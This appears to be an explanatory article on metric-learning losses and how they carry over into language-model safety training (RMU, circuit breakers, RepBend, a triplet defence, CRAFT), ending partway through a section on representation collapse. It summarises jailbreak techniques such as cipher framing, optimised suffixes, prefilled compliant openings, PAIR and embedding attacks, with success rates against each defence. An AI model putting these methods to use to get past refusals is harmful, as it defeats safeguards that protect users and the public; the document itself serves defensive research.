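# Failure modes of metric learning and whether they recur in safety representation training

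## Metric learning and the losses it uses

Metric learning trains a neural network to judge how similar two things are. The network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a vector (a list of numbers). Training adjusts the network until the vectors of similar inputs are close together and those of dissimilar inputs are far apart. The method dates back to signature checking in the early 1990s. It later became a standard way to build face recognition and image search, and engineers discovered how it fails as they used it.

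Since 2024, researchers have applied closely related training to language models, the systems behind chatbots, to make it harder for them to produce harmful answers even when a user tries to trick them. It is unclear which of metric learning's old failures carry over. Some follow from the training formula and should recur wherever people use it, while others may be specific to photographs of faces.

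### Two tasks: verification and retrieval

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun describe it as accepting or rejecting a claimed identity, and they measure false accepts and false rejects. A conventional classifier, with one output for each person it knows, suits this task badly because there may be thousands of people with a handful of photographs each, and most of the faces to be verified will be absent from the training data. Chopra and colleagues therefore trained a network to produce comparable vectors instead of names. In their harder experiment, they tested it on 40 people, none of whom had appeared in training.

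Such a network can verify whether two inputs match by checking whether the distance between them is below a threshold. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google system in which the squared distance between two faces ranges from 0 to 4. A threshold of 1.1 separates every match from every mismatch among the few difficult pairs the paper illustrates, which vary in pose and lighting. The system reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test set, a record at the time.

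Retrieval takes one item, the query, and looks for the nearest stored items. *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (Song, Jegelka and colleagues, 2016) mentions a product search over 10 million images. The usual score is recall at k, the share of queries for which at least one of the k nearest stored items belongs to the query's class. Retrieval needs only the order of the distances to be right, but verification applies one threshold to everyone, so a distance of 0.8 must also mean roughly the same thing for every face.

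### Vectors and distances

A network f maps an input x to a vector f(x), called the input's embedding or representation. In FaceNet, this vector has 128 numbers. Two common measures for comparing embeddings u and v are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, ‖u − v‖. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

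FaceNet scales every embedding to length one, which puts all faces on the surface of a sphere. There the two measures agree, because

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

and ranking by one is the same as ranking by the other. Off the sphere they part company. A vector can grow to ten times its length without any change in its cosine similarity to anything else. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, trained networks to recognise the same pedestrian in different camera images, and they left the scaling step out. One of their reasons was that it can hide trouble, such as embeddings that slowly shrink together or blow up.

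Training compares examples in small groups. The anchor is the reference example, say a photograph of Ada. The positive, such as another photograph of Ada, should lie near the anchor, and the negative, such as a photograph of somebody else, should lie far away. The margin is the separation beyond which a pair or triplet no longer produces a training signal.

### Four losses

A loss is a formula that scores how far the network's output is from the goal. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of examples and uses its gradient to shift the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. An example whose loss stays at zero under small weight changes has a zero gradient, so it contributes nothing to the shift.

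**Pairwise contrastive loss.** Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, gave this loss its familiar form. For two inputs at distance d, with y = 0 if they are similar and y = 1 if they are not, and with margin m,

$$L = (1-y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}d^2 + y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,m-d)^2$$

The contrastive loss sets an absolute target distance for every pair of items, which is zero if they are similar and at least a margin m if they are dissimilar. Hadsell and colleagues compare it to a set of springs. The spring between similar items pulls them together, with more force the farther apart they are. The spring between dissimilar items pushes them apart when they are closer than m and exerts no force otherwise. Without this push, the network could reach zero loss by giving every input the same vector.

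Absolute targets have drawbacks. Wu, Manmatha and colleagues object in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* that one fixed margin m gives visually varied classes no more room than visually uniform ones. Schroff and colleagues object to the pulling half of the loss because it draws all photographs of a person toward a single point.

**Triplet loss.** FaceNet replaces the absolute target with a comparison between two distances:

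$$L = \max\left(0,\ \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 + m\right)$$

The negative n must lie farther from the anchor a than the positive p does, by at least the margin, which is 0.2 in FaceNet. Hermans and colleagues use plain distances instead of squared ones, which makes the loss easier to compute by hand. Suppose the positive lies 0.6 from the anchor and the negative 1.0. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is max(0, 0.6 − 1.0 + 0.2) = max(0, −0.2) = 0. If the positive lies 0.9 from the anchor instead, the loss is 0.9 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.1. A retrieval system would still rank these two correctly, but the gap between their distances is only half the margin, so training continues.

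FaceNet squares the distances, so its formula gives the second triplet a loss of 0.81 − 1.00 + 0.2 = 0.01, a tenth of the loss with plain distances. A margin of 0.2 therefore sets a different requirement in the two versions. Hermans and colleagues noticed in early trials that squared distances made training more prone to collapse, though they ran no side-by-side comparison. Both versions constrain only the difference between the two distances, plain or squared. If the embeddings are not scaled to length one, plain distances of 3.0 and 3.3 satisfy the loss just as well as 0.6 and 1.0.

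**InfoNCE.** This loss sets many negatives against the positive at once, which turns training into a multiple-choice question: which of these candidates is the anchor's partner? It comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, whose network had, among other things, to pick the true continuation of a speech recording out of a set of distractors. They scored candidates with a learned matrix. The version now common, as in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), uses cosine similarity s divided by a temperature τ:

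$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s(a,p)/\tau)}{\exp(s(a,p)/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s(a,n_i)/\tau)}$$

InfoNCE has no margin. On the unit sphere, the distances 0.6 and 1.0 correspond to cosine similarities of 0.82 and 0.5. With that single negative and a temperature of 0.1, the InfoNCE loss is about 0.04, where the triplet loss was zero. For the harder triplet, with the positive at a distance of 0.9, it is about 0.33. InfoNCE therefore keeps pushing away a negative that the triplet loss ignores, though more weakly than it does in the harder triplet.

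How strongly the loss pushes a negative away from the anchor depends on that negative's share of the sum in the denominator. At a temperature of 0.1, a negative with cosine similarity 0.5 to the anchor has about 148 times the weight of one with similarity 0. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, call this an intrinsic ability to mine hard examples and argue that it removes the need to search for them separately.

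InfoNCE is mostly used for training without labels. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) explains that the positive is then usually an altered copy of the anchor image, cropped or recoloured, and that everything else in the batch counts as a negative regardless of its class. The loss would therefore push apart two photographs of different dogs.

**Supervised contrastive loss.** Khosla and colleagues put the labels back. Their loss treats every item in the batch that shares the anchor's label as a positive. For anchor i, with P(i) the set of its positives and z the embeddings, all of length one,

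$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Small changes to formulas like this can affect accuracy a good deal. When Khosla and colleagues moved the average over positives inside the logarithm, accuracy on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. Inside the logarithm, dividing by the number of positives only adds a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient.

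### Why most triplets soon teach nothing

The smallest dataset that Chopra and colleagues trained on had 350 photographs, ten each of 35 people. Any photograph can be the anchor, with 9 possible positives and 340 possible negatives, which makes 1,071,000 triplets. The number of triplets grows roughly with the cube of the number of photographs, and FaceNet trained on more than 100 million photographs. Training on every triplet is infeasible at that scale, and drawing triplets at random works poorly.

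Wu and colleagues explain this geometrically. If embeddings spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, and n is large, the distance between two random points is nearly always close to √2 (about 1.41), with a variance of 1/(2n). In 128 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.06. In the first triplet above, the positive is at 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, so a negative produces a loss only if it lies within 0.8 of the anchor. That is almost ten standard deviations below the average distance to a random point. With the positive at 0.9, the threshold is still about five standard deviations below the average. Wu and colleagues report that learned embeddings follow a very similar distribution, so the argument extends beyond the idealised case.

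Hermans and colleagues illustrate the same point with pedestrians, arguing that we learn a lot from seeing two similar-looking strangers but nothing from being told repeatedly that people in differently coloured clothes are different people.

Tomchak, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Difficulty*, trained a network on Labeled Faces in the Wild with a margin of 0.3 and counted the triplets with zero loss. These made up 80% of triplets by the fourth pass through the data and 95% by the twenty-second. Between those two points, the average fall in the loss per pass shrank from 2.3% to 0.61%. The share of zero-loss triplets was this high even though the training used a form of hard-negative selection within each triplet, rather than purely random triplets.

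In the same experiment, triplets kept changing even after their loss reached zero. The median gap between negative and positive distances kept growing, to about 1.1 by the end, although the loss required only 0.3. Tomchak and colleagues attribute this to the few remaining hard triplets, which reshape the whole space and so move the easy ones too.

*Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss* (Zeng, 2025) found that 65% of pairs were still active, compared with 38% of triplets, on two small image datasets. The paper attributes the difference to the contrastive loss, which it says keeps updating pairs that already meet the margin. But under the formula of Hadsell and colleagues, dissimilar pairs that meet the margin have zero loss and are not updated. A likelier explanation is that similar pairs have a positive loss at any distance above zero, and half of the pairs in Zeng's sample were similar.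 If all the similar pairs were active, only about 30% of the dissimilar pairs were.

Programs usually divide the summed loss by the number of triplets in the batch, which makes the problem worse. Late in training, most triplets have zero loss, so averaging over all of them dilutes the contribution of the few informative ones. *Cross-Modal Retrieval in the Cooking Context* (2018), which matches recipes to images, instead divides by the number of active triplets, those with nonzero loss.

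That keeps the signal from fading but does not supply new informative examples. The training procedure has to select them, as FaceNet does by searching each large batch for suitable negatives. Wu and colleagues argue that the choice of examples matters at least as much as the choice of loss. They found that a contrastive loss works almost as well as a triplet loss when both use the same sampling.

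### What can go wrong

The network may give different inputs the same or nearly the same vector (representation collapse). The loss may keep pushing dissimilar items apart without limit. Training that favours hard examples may favour mislabelled examples or outliers. The data may mark two items as dissimilar although they belong together (a false negative). Classes with many examples may outweigh classes with few during training. A published comparison may credit a new loss with gains that had other causes.

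### Language models, briefly

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a revised vector that draws on the other tokens it has access to. This revised vector is the hidden state at that token and layer. Hidden states take the place of embeddings, and one can compute Euclidean or cosine distances between them just as between face embeddings.

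A language model produces many more vectors per input than FaceNet, which produces one per photograph. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with downloadable weights, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 3,200 vectors. Anyone who wants to apply a contrastive loss must first decide which of them to compare. FaceNet's embedding is also its final output, used only to calculate distances, whereas later layers of a language model go on computing with the hidden state. Changing the hidden state therefore changes what the model writes, and may turn it into nonsense.

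Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Changing every weight is expensive, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes an original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With an inner width of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% of that. Since W doesn't change, switching off the correction restores the original model, which is convenient for any method that compares new hidden states with old ones.

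Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests, either by showing them examples of refusals or by rewarding refusals over compliance. This training targets what the model writes and may leave it able to produce the harmful answer, which a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal) can often draw out. Some jailbreaks put the request inside a story or a cipher. Others add a string of odd characters found by automated search, or supply the opening words of a compliant reply for the model to continue. Training on the model's hidden states is meant to stop the harmful answer before it becomes text, however the request is worded.

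## How language-model safety training borrows these losses

Training of this kind starts with two copies of the same model. One is frozen and serves as the reference model, while the other is trained. Both process the same harmful and harmless texts, and the loss compares their hidden states. A push term moves the trained copy's hidden states for harmful text away from the reference model's, and a retain term keeps its hidden states for harmless text close to the reference model's. Four methods published in 2024 and 2025 implement this setup in different ways.

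In the formulas below, h is a hidden state in the frozen copy, and h′ is the hidden state in the learning copy for the same text, token and layer. The subscript x marks a harmful text, and b marks a benign one.

### RMU: one random target for everything harmful

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who wrote multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking and wanted a model that fails them but remains capable otherwise. The loss has two terms, which the Alignment Forum post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* sets out:

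$$L = \|h'_x - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h'_b - h_b\|^2$$

Here u is a random vector of length one, fixed throughout training. The number c sets the target's length, and α sets the weight of the retain term. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), the entries of u come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so none is negative.

Every harmful text has the same target. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes a model that should forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If the hidden states for both facts reach the target, later layers receive the same vector for both parents, so the model must give the same answer for both or no answer.

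Both terms of the RMU loss pull states toward a target, so it is not a contrastive loss. One term pulls harmful states toward the random vector, and the other pulls harmless states toward their old positions. The formula doesn't measure how far a harmful state has moved from its old position, so the state moves only because its target is somewhere else.

Li and colleagues at first used a more meaningful target, in a method called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. They subtracted the hidden state for a prompt such as "You are an expert at penetration testing" from the one for "You are a novice at penetration testing", then shifted each harmful state along the difference. On Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, this early version cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

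The harmful texts were biology papers, which were also a source for the test questions, and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but they used Wikipedia articles instead. Training worked better when the harmless texts were clearly different from the harmful ones, apparently because closely related texts retaught the model what it was supposed to forget.

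*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports that the first term fails to converge when the hidden states are longer than c. This makes RMU less effective in the middle and last layers of a model.

### Circuit breakers: perpendicular to the old state

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, turned the same idea from forgetting facts to blocking harmful answers. In their view a random target is unnecessary. If the old hidden state led to a harmful answer, the new one should have as little in common with it as possible, so they train it to be perpendicular:

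$$L = c_s \max\left(0,\ \cos(h'_x, h_x)\right) + c_r\,\|h'_b - h_b\|$$

If the new and old states have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the push term is 0.6. The push term is zero whenever the similarity is zero or negative. Without the maximum, training would keep turning the state until it pointed in the opposite direction.

The two weights change during training. At step t out of T, they are

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\tfrac{t}{2T}$$

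For Llama 3 8B, α is 10, so the push term starts with a weight of 10 and the retain term with a weight near 0. Halfway through training, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training first pushes the model out of its harmful states, then increasingly preserves its old behaviour on everything else.

The procedure takes 150 steps with batches of 16, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The loss uses only layers 10 and 20, and for harmful texts it covers the tokens of both the request and the answer.

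Zou and colleagues used an uncensored language model to write the harmful requests and answers. They removed any that closely resembled those in HarmBench, the set of harmful requests they later used to test the defence. The harmless texts came from UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary conversations, and XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated refusal.

This training needs to change the hidden states that produce harmful answers, but in a model that already refuses well, a harmful request produces hidden states that lead to a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request and kept only the harmful answer. For Llama 3, this lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing.

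They compared several push terms on the same task. With Llama 3, RMU's loss failed to converge. Using a new random target at every step worked if the target's entries were positive, though attacks then succeeded 9.7% of the time instead of 2.5%. It failed if the entries were centred on zero. A likely reason is that random vectors with positive entries all point in roughly the same direction. Two vectors with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Zero-centred vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their pulls cancel out over many steps.

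On Mistral 7B, another small open model, RMU's loss did converge, and it left a lower average attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%). But the RMU version also scored lower on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, with 7.1 against 7.5 for the cosine version.

### How close circuit breakers are to a contrastive loss

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, argue that the circuit-breaker loss is a form of the pairwise contrastive loss that Hadsell and colleagues introduced in 2006. This is easy to check. For a dissimilar pair at distance d with margin m, the 2006 loss is ½ max(0, m − d)². Let the distance be 1 minus the cosine similarity, and let the margin be 1:

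$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max\left(0,\ 1 - (1 - \cos)\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\ \cos)^2$$

This is the circuit-breaker push term except for the factor of ½, which the weight c_s can absorb, and the square, which does matter. Simko and colleagues print the 2006 loss without the square, which makes the match exact, but Hadsell and colleagues included it.

Both versions reach zero when the two states are perpendicular, but their slopes differ. The slope of the squared version equals the cosine similarity, so it falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the states approach perpendicular. The slope of the circuit-breaker term stays at 1 until the states are perpendicular, then drops abruptly to 0.

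The pull half needs a second adjustment. Circuit breakers use Euclidean distance for harmless text, so the retain term captures changes in length, which 1 minus the cosine would ignore. The formal proof by Simko and colleagues therefore uses a different distance in each half. More accurately, circuit breakers use a pairwise contrastive loss with an unsquared push term based on cosine distance and a pull term based on Euclidean distance.

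In face verification, a dissimilar pair consists of photographs of two people. In circuit-breaker training, every pair consists of the states that the old and new copies of the model produce for the same text, and the pair counts as dissimilar if that text is harmful. The loss never compares a harmful text with a harmless one, or two harmful texts with each other. Simko and colleagues point out that it therefore has no mechanism for separating harmful from harmless states or for gathering the harmful ones together.

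### RepBend: a Euclidean push and a common direction

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, took their inspiration from activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states while it writes. Their method, RepBend, trains the change into the weights instead. Its loss has four terms:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|h'_b - h_b\| - \alpha\,\|h'_x - h_x\| - \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

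The first is a retain term, and the second is the push term. The push term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the new harmful state moves farther from the old one. The term has no margin or other limit on this distance, so training can diverge.

The third term averages the cosine similarity over all pairs in a set A of new hidden states for harmful requests. Because of the minus sign, training makes these states point in similar directions. The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the two copies' next-token predictions on harmless text. It therefore protects what the model writes, while the retain term protects the hidden states that lead up to it.

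The third term gathers harmful states together, and it should also draw harmful answers toward refusals. Set A contains harmful requests followed by either harmful answers or refusals. RepBend counts the refusals as safe text, so the retain term keeps their hidden states from moving easily. Drawing harmful answers toward refusals fits the stated aim of Yousefpour and colleagues, who want responses to harmful requests to settle on a single "refusal-like" direction.

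They set α to 0.5, β to 0.1 and γ to 0.3. The retain term covers every layer, but the push term covers only layer 20 and above, where they found it worked best. Training takes 300 steps for Mistral 7B and 450 for Llama 3 8B.

The data come in equal parts of 10,000 samples from UltraChat and two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Both safety datasets include requests already written as jailbreaks. For WildJailbreak, an uncensored model generated harmful answers, so the same request could appear once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal.

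### The triplet defence

Simko and colleagues go a step further and use the triplet loss itself. They compute the average of the new hidden states for all harmful texts in the batch, written h̄′ here, and build two kinds of triplet around it:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\left(0,\ d(h'_x, \bar h') - d(h'_x, h_x) + m_h\right)$$

$$L_{\text{benign}} = \max\left(0,\ d(h'_b, h_b) - d(h'_b, \bar h') + m_b\right)$$

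In the harmful triplet, the anchor is the new state of a harmful text, the positive is the batch average, and the negative is the text's own old state. In the benign triplet, the anchor is the new state of a harmless text, the positive is that text's old state, and the negative is the harmful average. One equation in the paper shows a harmful state as the anchor in the second distance of the benign triplet. The training algorithm uses the harmless state there, and only that version pushes harmless states away from harmful ones.

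The full loss adds a KL term like RepBend's. The weights are 0.5 for the benign triplet, 0.4 for the harmful triplet and 0.9 for the KL term. Unlike the other three methods, the triplet defence compares harmful and harmless texts directly.

The margins are 1,500 for harmful text and 500 for harmless text. FaceNet's margin of 0.2 suited vectors of length one, which are never more than 2 apart, but hidden states have no such limit. Suppose a harmful state is 200 from the batch average and 900 from its old position. Its loss is 200 − 900 + 1,500 = 800, and the loss reaches zero only when the state is at least 1,500 farther from its old position than from the average.

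The distance d is a balanced mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so if the two have equal weights, the Euclidean part must supply nearly all of the distance needed to meet margins this large.

Simko and colleagues trained on 10,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat and 10,000 harmful examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Training took 1,100 steps and used the hidden states of layers 20 to 31. In a second version, 30% of the harmful states came from an adversary that searched for difficult ones during training.

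They also show that circuit breakers and RepBend (without its KL term) are special cases of their loss. Circuit breakers result from deleting both distances to the batch average and choosing the right distance function and margin for the remaining terms. RepBend results from a margin so large that training can never satisfy it, which amounts to having no margin.

An experiment partly supports the algebra. When the model was retrained without either distance to the batch average, an attack on its input vectors succeeded 38.0% of the time, averaged over six settings, compared with 38.7% for the published circuit-breaker model. The retrained model still had a KL term and the mixed distance, and it was trained on different data, so the close agreement may be partly due to chance.

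### Where the analogy stops

Safety training borrows metric learning's pulling and pushing, but much of the setting is different. A face dataset has thousands of fairly narrow classes, one per person, whereas safety training has two broad ones. "Harmful" covers both a recipe for a poison and a racist letter to a colleague, and "harmless" covers nearly everything else people write. RepBend and the triplet defence both pull harmful examples together, although they may have little in common apart from the label.

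The fixed points are also new. In FaceNet, all the vectors move and only their distances from one another matter, so rotating the whole space would not change the loss or the accuracy. A language model would stop working if its hidden states rotated while the later layers stayed the same. The frozen copy prevents this by giving each harmless text an absolute position to return to. Even the triplet defence, which Simko and colleagues recommend for its relative distances, measures them partly from frozen states.

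Metric learning has to build a useful representation space, while safety training starts with a language model that already has one. Circuit-breaker training runs for 150 steps and should leave most of that space unchanged, so damage to existing abilities is a bigger worry than failure to learn new ones.

The largest difference is in the output. Face verification uses distances directly, which is close to what its loss trains for. A chatbot has to produce text, and the push term does not specify what that text should be. A perpendicular hidden state could lead to a refusal, to nonsense or, in principle, to a harmful answer computed in a different way. Zou and colleagues report that, when attacked, the model commonly starts the harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text. Low loss is therefore weak evidence of safety, so researchers have to attack the finished model and read what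 it writes.

### How well the defences resist attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that a judge model rates as producing harmful content. Zou and colleagues tested requests from HarmBench under nine attacks and with no attack. They used HarmBench's classifier as the judge and checked its verdicts by hand. They don't report how many requests they used in these tests.

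The average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B. Supplying the opening words of a compliant answer worked 84.9% of the time on the original Llama model and 3.3% of the time on the defended one. The defense was weakest for Mistral against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR still succeeded 23.3% of the time.

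Simko and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with two judges. HarmBench's classifier outputs yes or no. StrongREJECT, a smaller model, outputs a score between 0 and 1, and they counted anything above 0.5 as a success. The GCG attack searches for a string of odd characters to append to the request, and REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger version of it. The embedding attack adjusts the model's input vectors instead of adding text, which requires access to the model's internals. The first figure in each cell is from HarmBench and the second is from StrongREJECT.

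| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG | GCG | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% / 40.0% | 31.3% / 18.8% | 100% / 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% / 3.8% | 2.9% / 1.4% | 90.2% / 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% / 6.3% | 2.9% / 0% | 73.2% / 39.0% |
| Triplet | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 65.9% / 12.2% |
| Triplet with adversarial examples | 3.8% / 2.5% | 0% / 0% | 75.6% / 4.9% |

The first two attacks covered 80 harmful requests, according to the paper, but some GCG figures correspond to one or two successes out of 70, so a few runs may be missing. The embedding attack covered 41 requests, with six attempts at each under different settings, and only the most harmful of the six results counted.

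Simko and colleagues summarise these results as a fall from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% for REINFORCE-GCG, both relative to circuit breakers. The embedding-attack figures come from StrongREJECT and the version with adversarial examples, while the REINFORCE-GCG figures come from HarmBench and the version without them. Measured with HarmBench, the fall for embedding attacks would be from 90% to 76%.

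They suspect that HarmBench's classifier reacts to the opening words of an answer even when the rest is nonsense. That is plausible for defences that tend to make answers break off partway through. But it also means that the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. On Mistral 7B, the choice of judge even changes which defence looks better. The embedding attack's success rate was 97.6% against the triplet defence and 85.4% against circuit breakers according to HarmBench, but 34.2% and 41.5% according to StrongREJECT.

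The attack's settings matter too. Zou and colleagues had measured only a 9.6% success rate for embedding attacks on the same circuit-breaker model. Simko and colleagues used a different optimiser, started from meaningful phrases instead of a row of x's, and kept the best of six attempts.

Yousefpour and colleagues ran eight tests, most of them scored by HarmBench's classifier. On Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 34.0% for the original model, 10.8% with RMU, 8.0% with the published circuit breakers and 3.1% with RepBend. On Mistral 7B, the rates were 60.6%, 16.2%, 11.7% and 3.2%, in the same order. All three methods make attacks much harder, and each new method outperforms its predecessors in the paper that introduces it.

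It is less clear that changing the hidden states is necessary. Zou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the same data to detect from the unchanged hidden states when the model began a harmful answer, and to stop it. Across five kinds of test on Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 32.6% without a defence, 6.8% with the better classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. However, the attackers did not know about the classifier and might have done better if they had.

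*SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks and defences, found that Hidden State Guard, which reads a model's hidden states, was the most effective defence it tested. Against one adaptive attack on Mistral, Hidden State Guard had a defence success rate of 100%, compared with 89.9% for circuit breakers. Much of the protection may come from hidden states already differing between harmful and harmless text, a difference that a defence can use with or without a contrastive loss.

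### Contrastive training on written-out reasoning

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contain harmful material even when the answer is a refusal. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called CRAFT, which is closer to metric learning than the other four.

CRAFT takes the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning and passes it through a small extra network, which outputs a vector z of length one. Each piece of reasoning has one of three labels: safe, unsafe or "rethink", for cases that are not clearly harmful but need another look. Each label has a centre μ, a running average of its members. The main loss compares z with two of these centres:

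$$\max\left(0,\ \eta - z\cdot\mu_{\text{safe}} + z\cdot\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

This is a triplet loss with margin η, in which the centres serve as the positive and the negative. As printed, the formula would draw unsafe reasoning toward the safe centre as well. According to the paper, unsafe reasoning moves toward its own centre, which would require swapping the two centres for unsafe examples. A further term draws reasoning toward the rethink centre. An InfoNCE loss pulls together two altered copies of the same reasoning and pushes them away from the rest of the batch.

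Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for reasoning that is close to the safe centre, for safe answers, and for agreement between its reasoning and its answers. Luo and colleagues used 2,500 harmful prompts and added harmless ones after finding that safety data alone made the model refuse too much.

CRAFT was tested on two sets of jailbreak prompts, with both the reasoning and the answers scored from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. The average score fell from 0.524 to 0.099 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 0.567 to 0.062 for a version of Llama 8B trained to reason. The best competing method scored 0.130 and 0.084, respectively. StrongREJECT graded the answers, but its score was also a reward during training, so part of that improvement may reflect optimization for StrongREJECT's scoring rather than safer answers. GPT-4o graded the reasoning, so those scores are less open to this objection.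 On one of the two prompt sets, Qwen's reasoning score fell from 0.687 to 0.165.

Removing the contrastive stage raised Qwen's average from 0.099 to 0.423. This increase can't be attributed to the contrastive loss alone, because two of the three rewards depend on the vectors that stage produces, so removing it also disables most of the reinforcement learning. Keeping the contrastive stage and removing only the reward for closeness to the safe centre raised the average to 0.353.

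## Representation collapse

A network that gives every input nearly the same vector is useless for judging similarity, but its loss can still be lower than at the start of training. This lack of variation is called representation collapse, and it takes three forms.

### Total, dimensional and class collapse

In total collapse, every input gets the same vector. In dimensional collapse, inputs get different vectors, but the vectors differ along only a few of the available directions. In class collapse, all members of a class share one vector, and each class has a different one.

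Suppose a network turns each photograph into two numbers, and there are two photographs of Ada and two of Ben:

| | Ada 1 | Ada 2 | Ben 1 | Ben 2 | Variance of each number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−2, −1) | 6.5 and 1 |
| Total collapse | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 |
| Dimensional collapse | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (−3, 0) | (−2, 0) | 6.5 and 0 |
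| Class collapse | (2.5, 0) | (2.5, 0) | (−2.5, 0) | (−2.5, 0) | 6.25 and 0 |

Dimensional collapse leaves the embeddings of Ada's two photographs 1 apart, whereas class collapse maps both photographs to the same point. Class collapse also puts all the embeddings in this example on a line, because only two distinct points remain. In general, k collapsed classes span at most k − 1 directions, so two classes, such as harmful and harmless, span at most one direction.

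In a real network, the directions in which the embeddings still vary rarely line up with the axes. Researchers therefore compute the embeddings' covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, and take its singular values, which give the variance along each independent direction. The effective rank summarizes these variances in one number. A common version takes each direction's share of the total variance, computes the entropy of these shares and exponentiates it. The result is 2 for two equally strong directions, 1 for a single direction and about 1.5 for the healthy row above.

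Exact collapse is rare. *SADL* (2026), a study of how collapse arises, reports that training more often concentrates the variance in a few directions or shrinks the cloud of vectors almost to nothing. One of its audits flagged runs whose effective rank had fallen below half that of a healthy run at the same stage. The study also tracks overall scale, which matters because effective rank doesn't change when the cloud shrinks evenly.

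### Why a single point can win

Suppose a triplet is in the wrong order, with the positive at a distance of 1.0 from the anchor and the negative at 0.6. With unsquared distances and a margin of 0.2, the loss is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6. The model could lower this loss by learning what the anchor and the positive have in common, but it could also do so by shrinking all distances. Halving them reduces the loss to 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, and shrinking them to zero reduces it to 0.2, the margin.

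A triplet in the right order, with the positive at 0.6 and the negative at 1.0, resists shrinking. Its loss is zero at full size and still zero at half size, since 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0. Below half size the loss rises, and it also reaches 0.2 when the distances are zero. If s is the factor by which all distances shrink, both cases follow from

$$L(s) = \max\left(0,\ s\,(d_p - d_n) + m\right)$$

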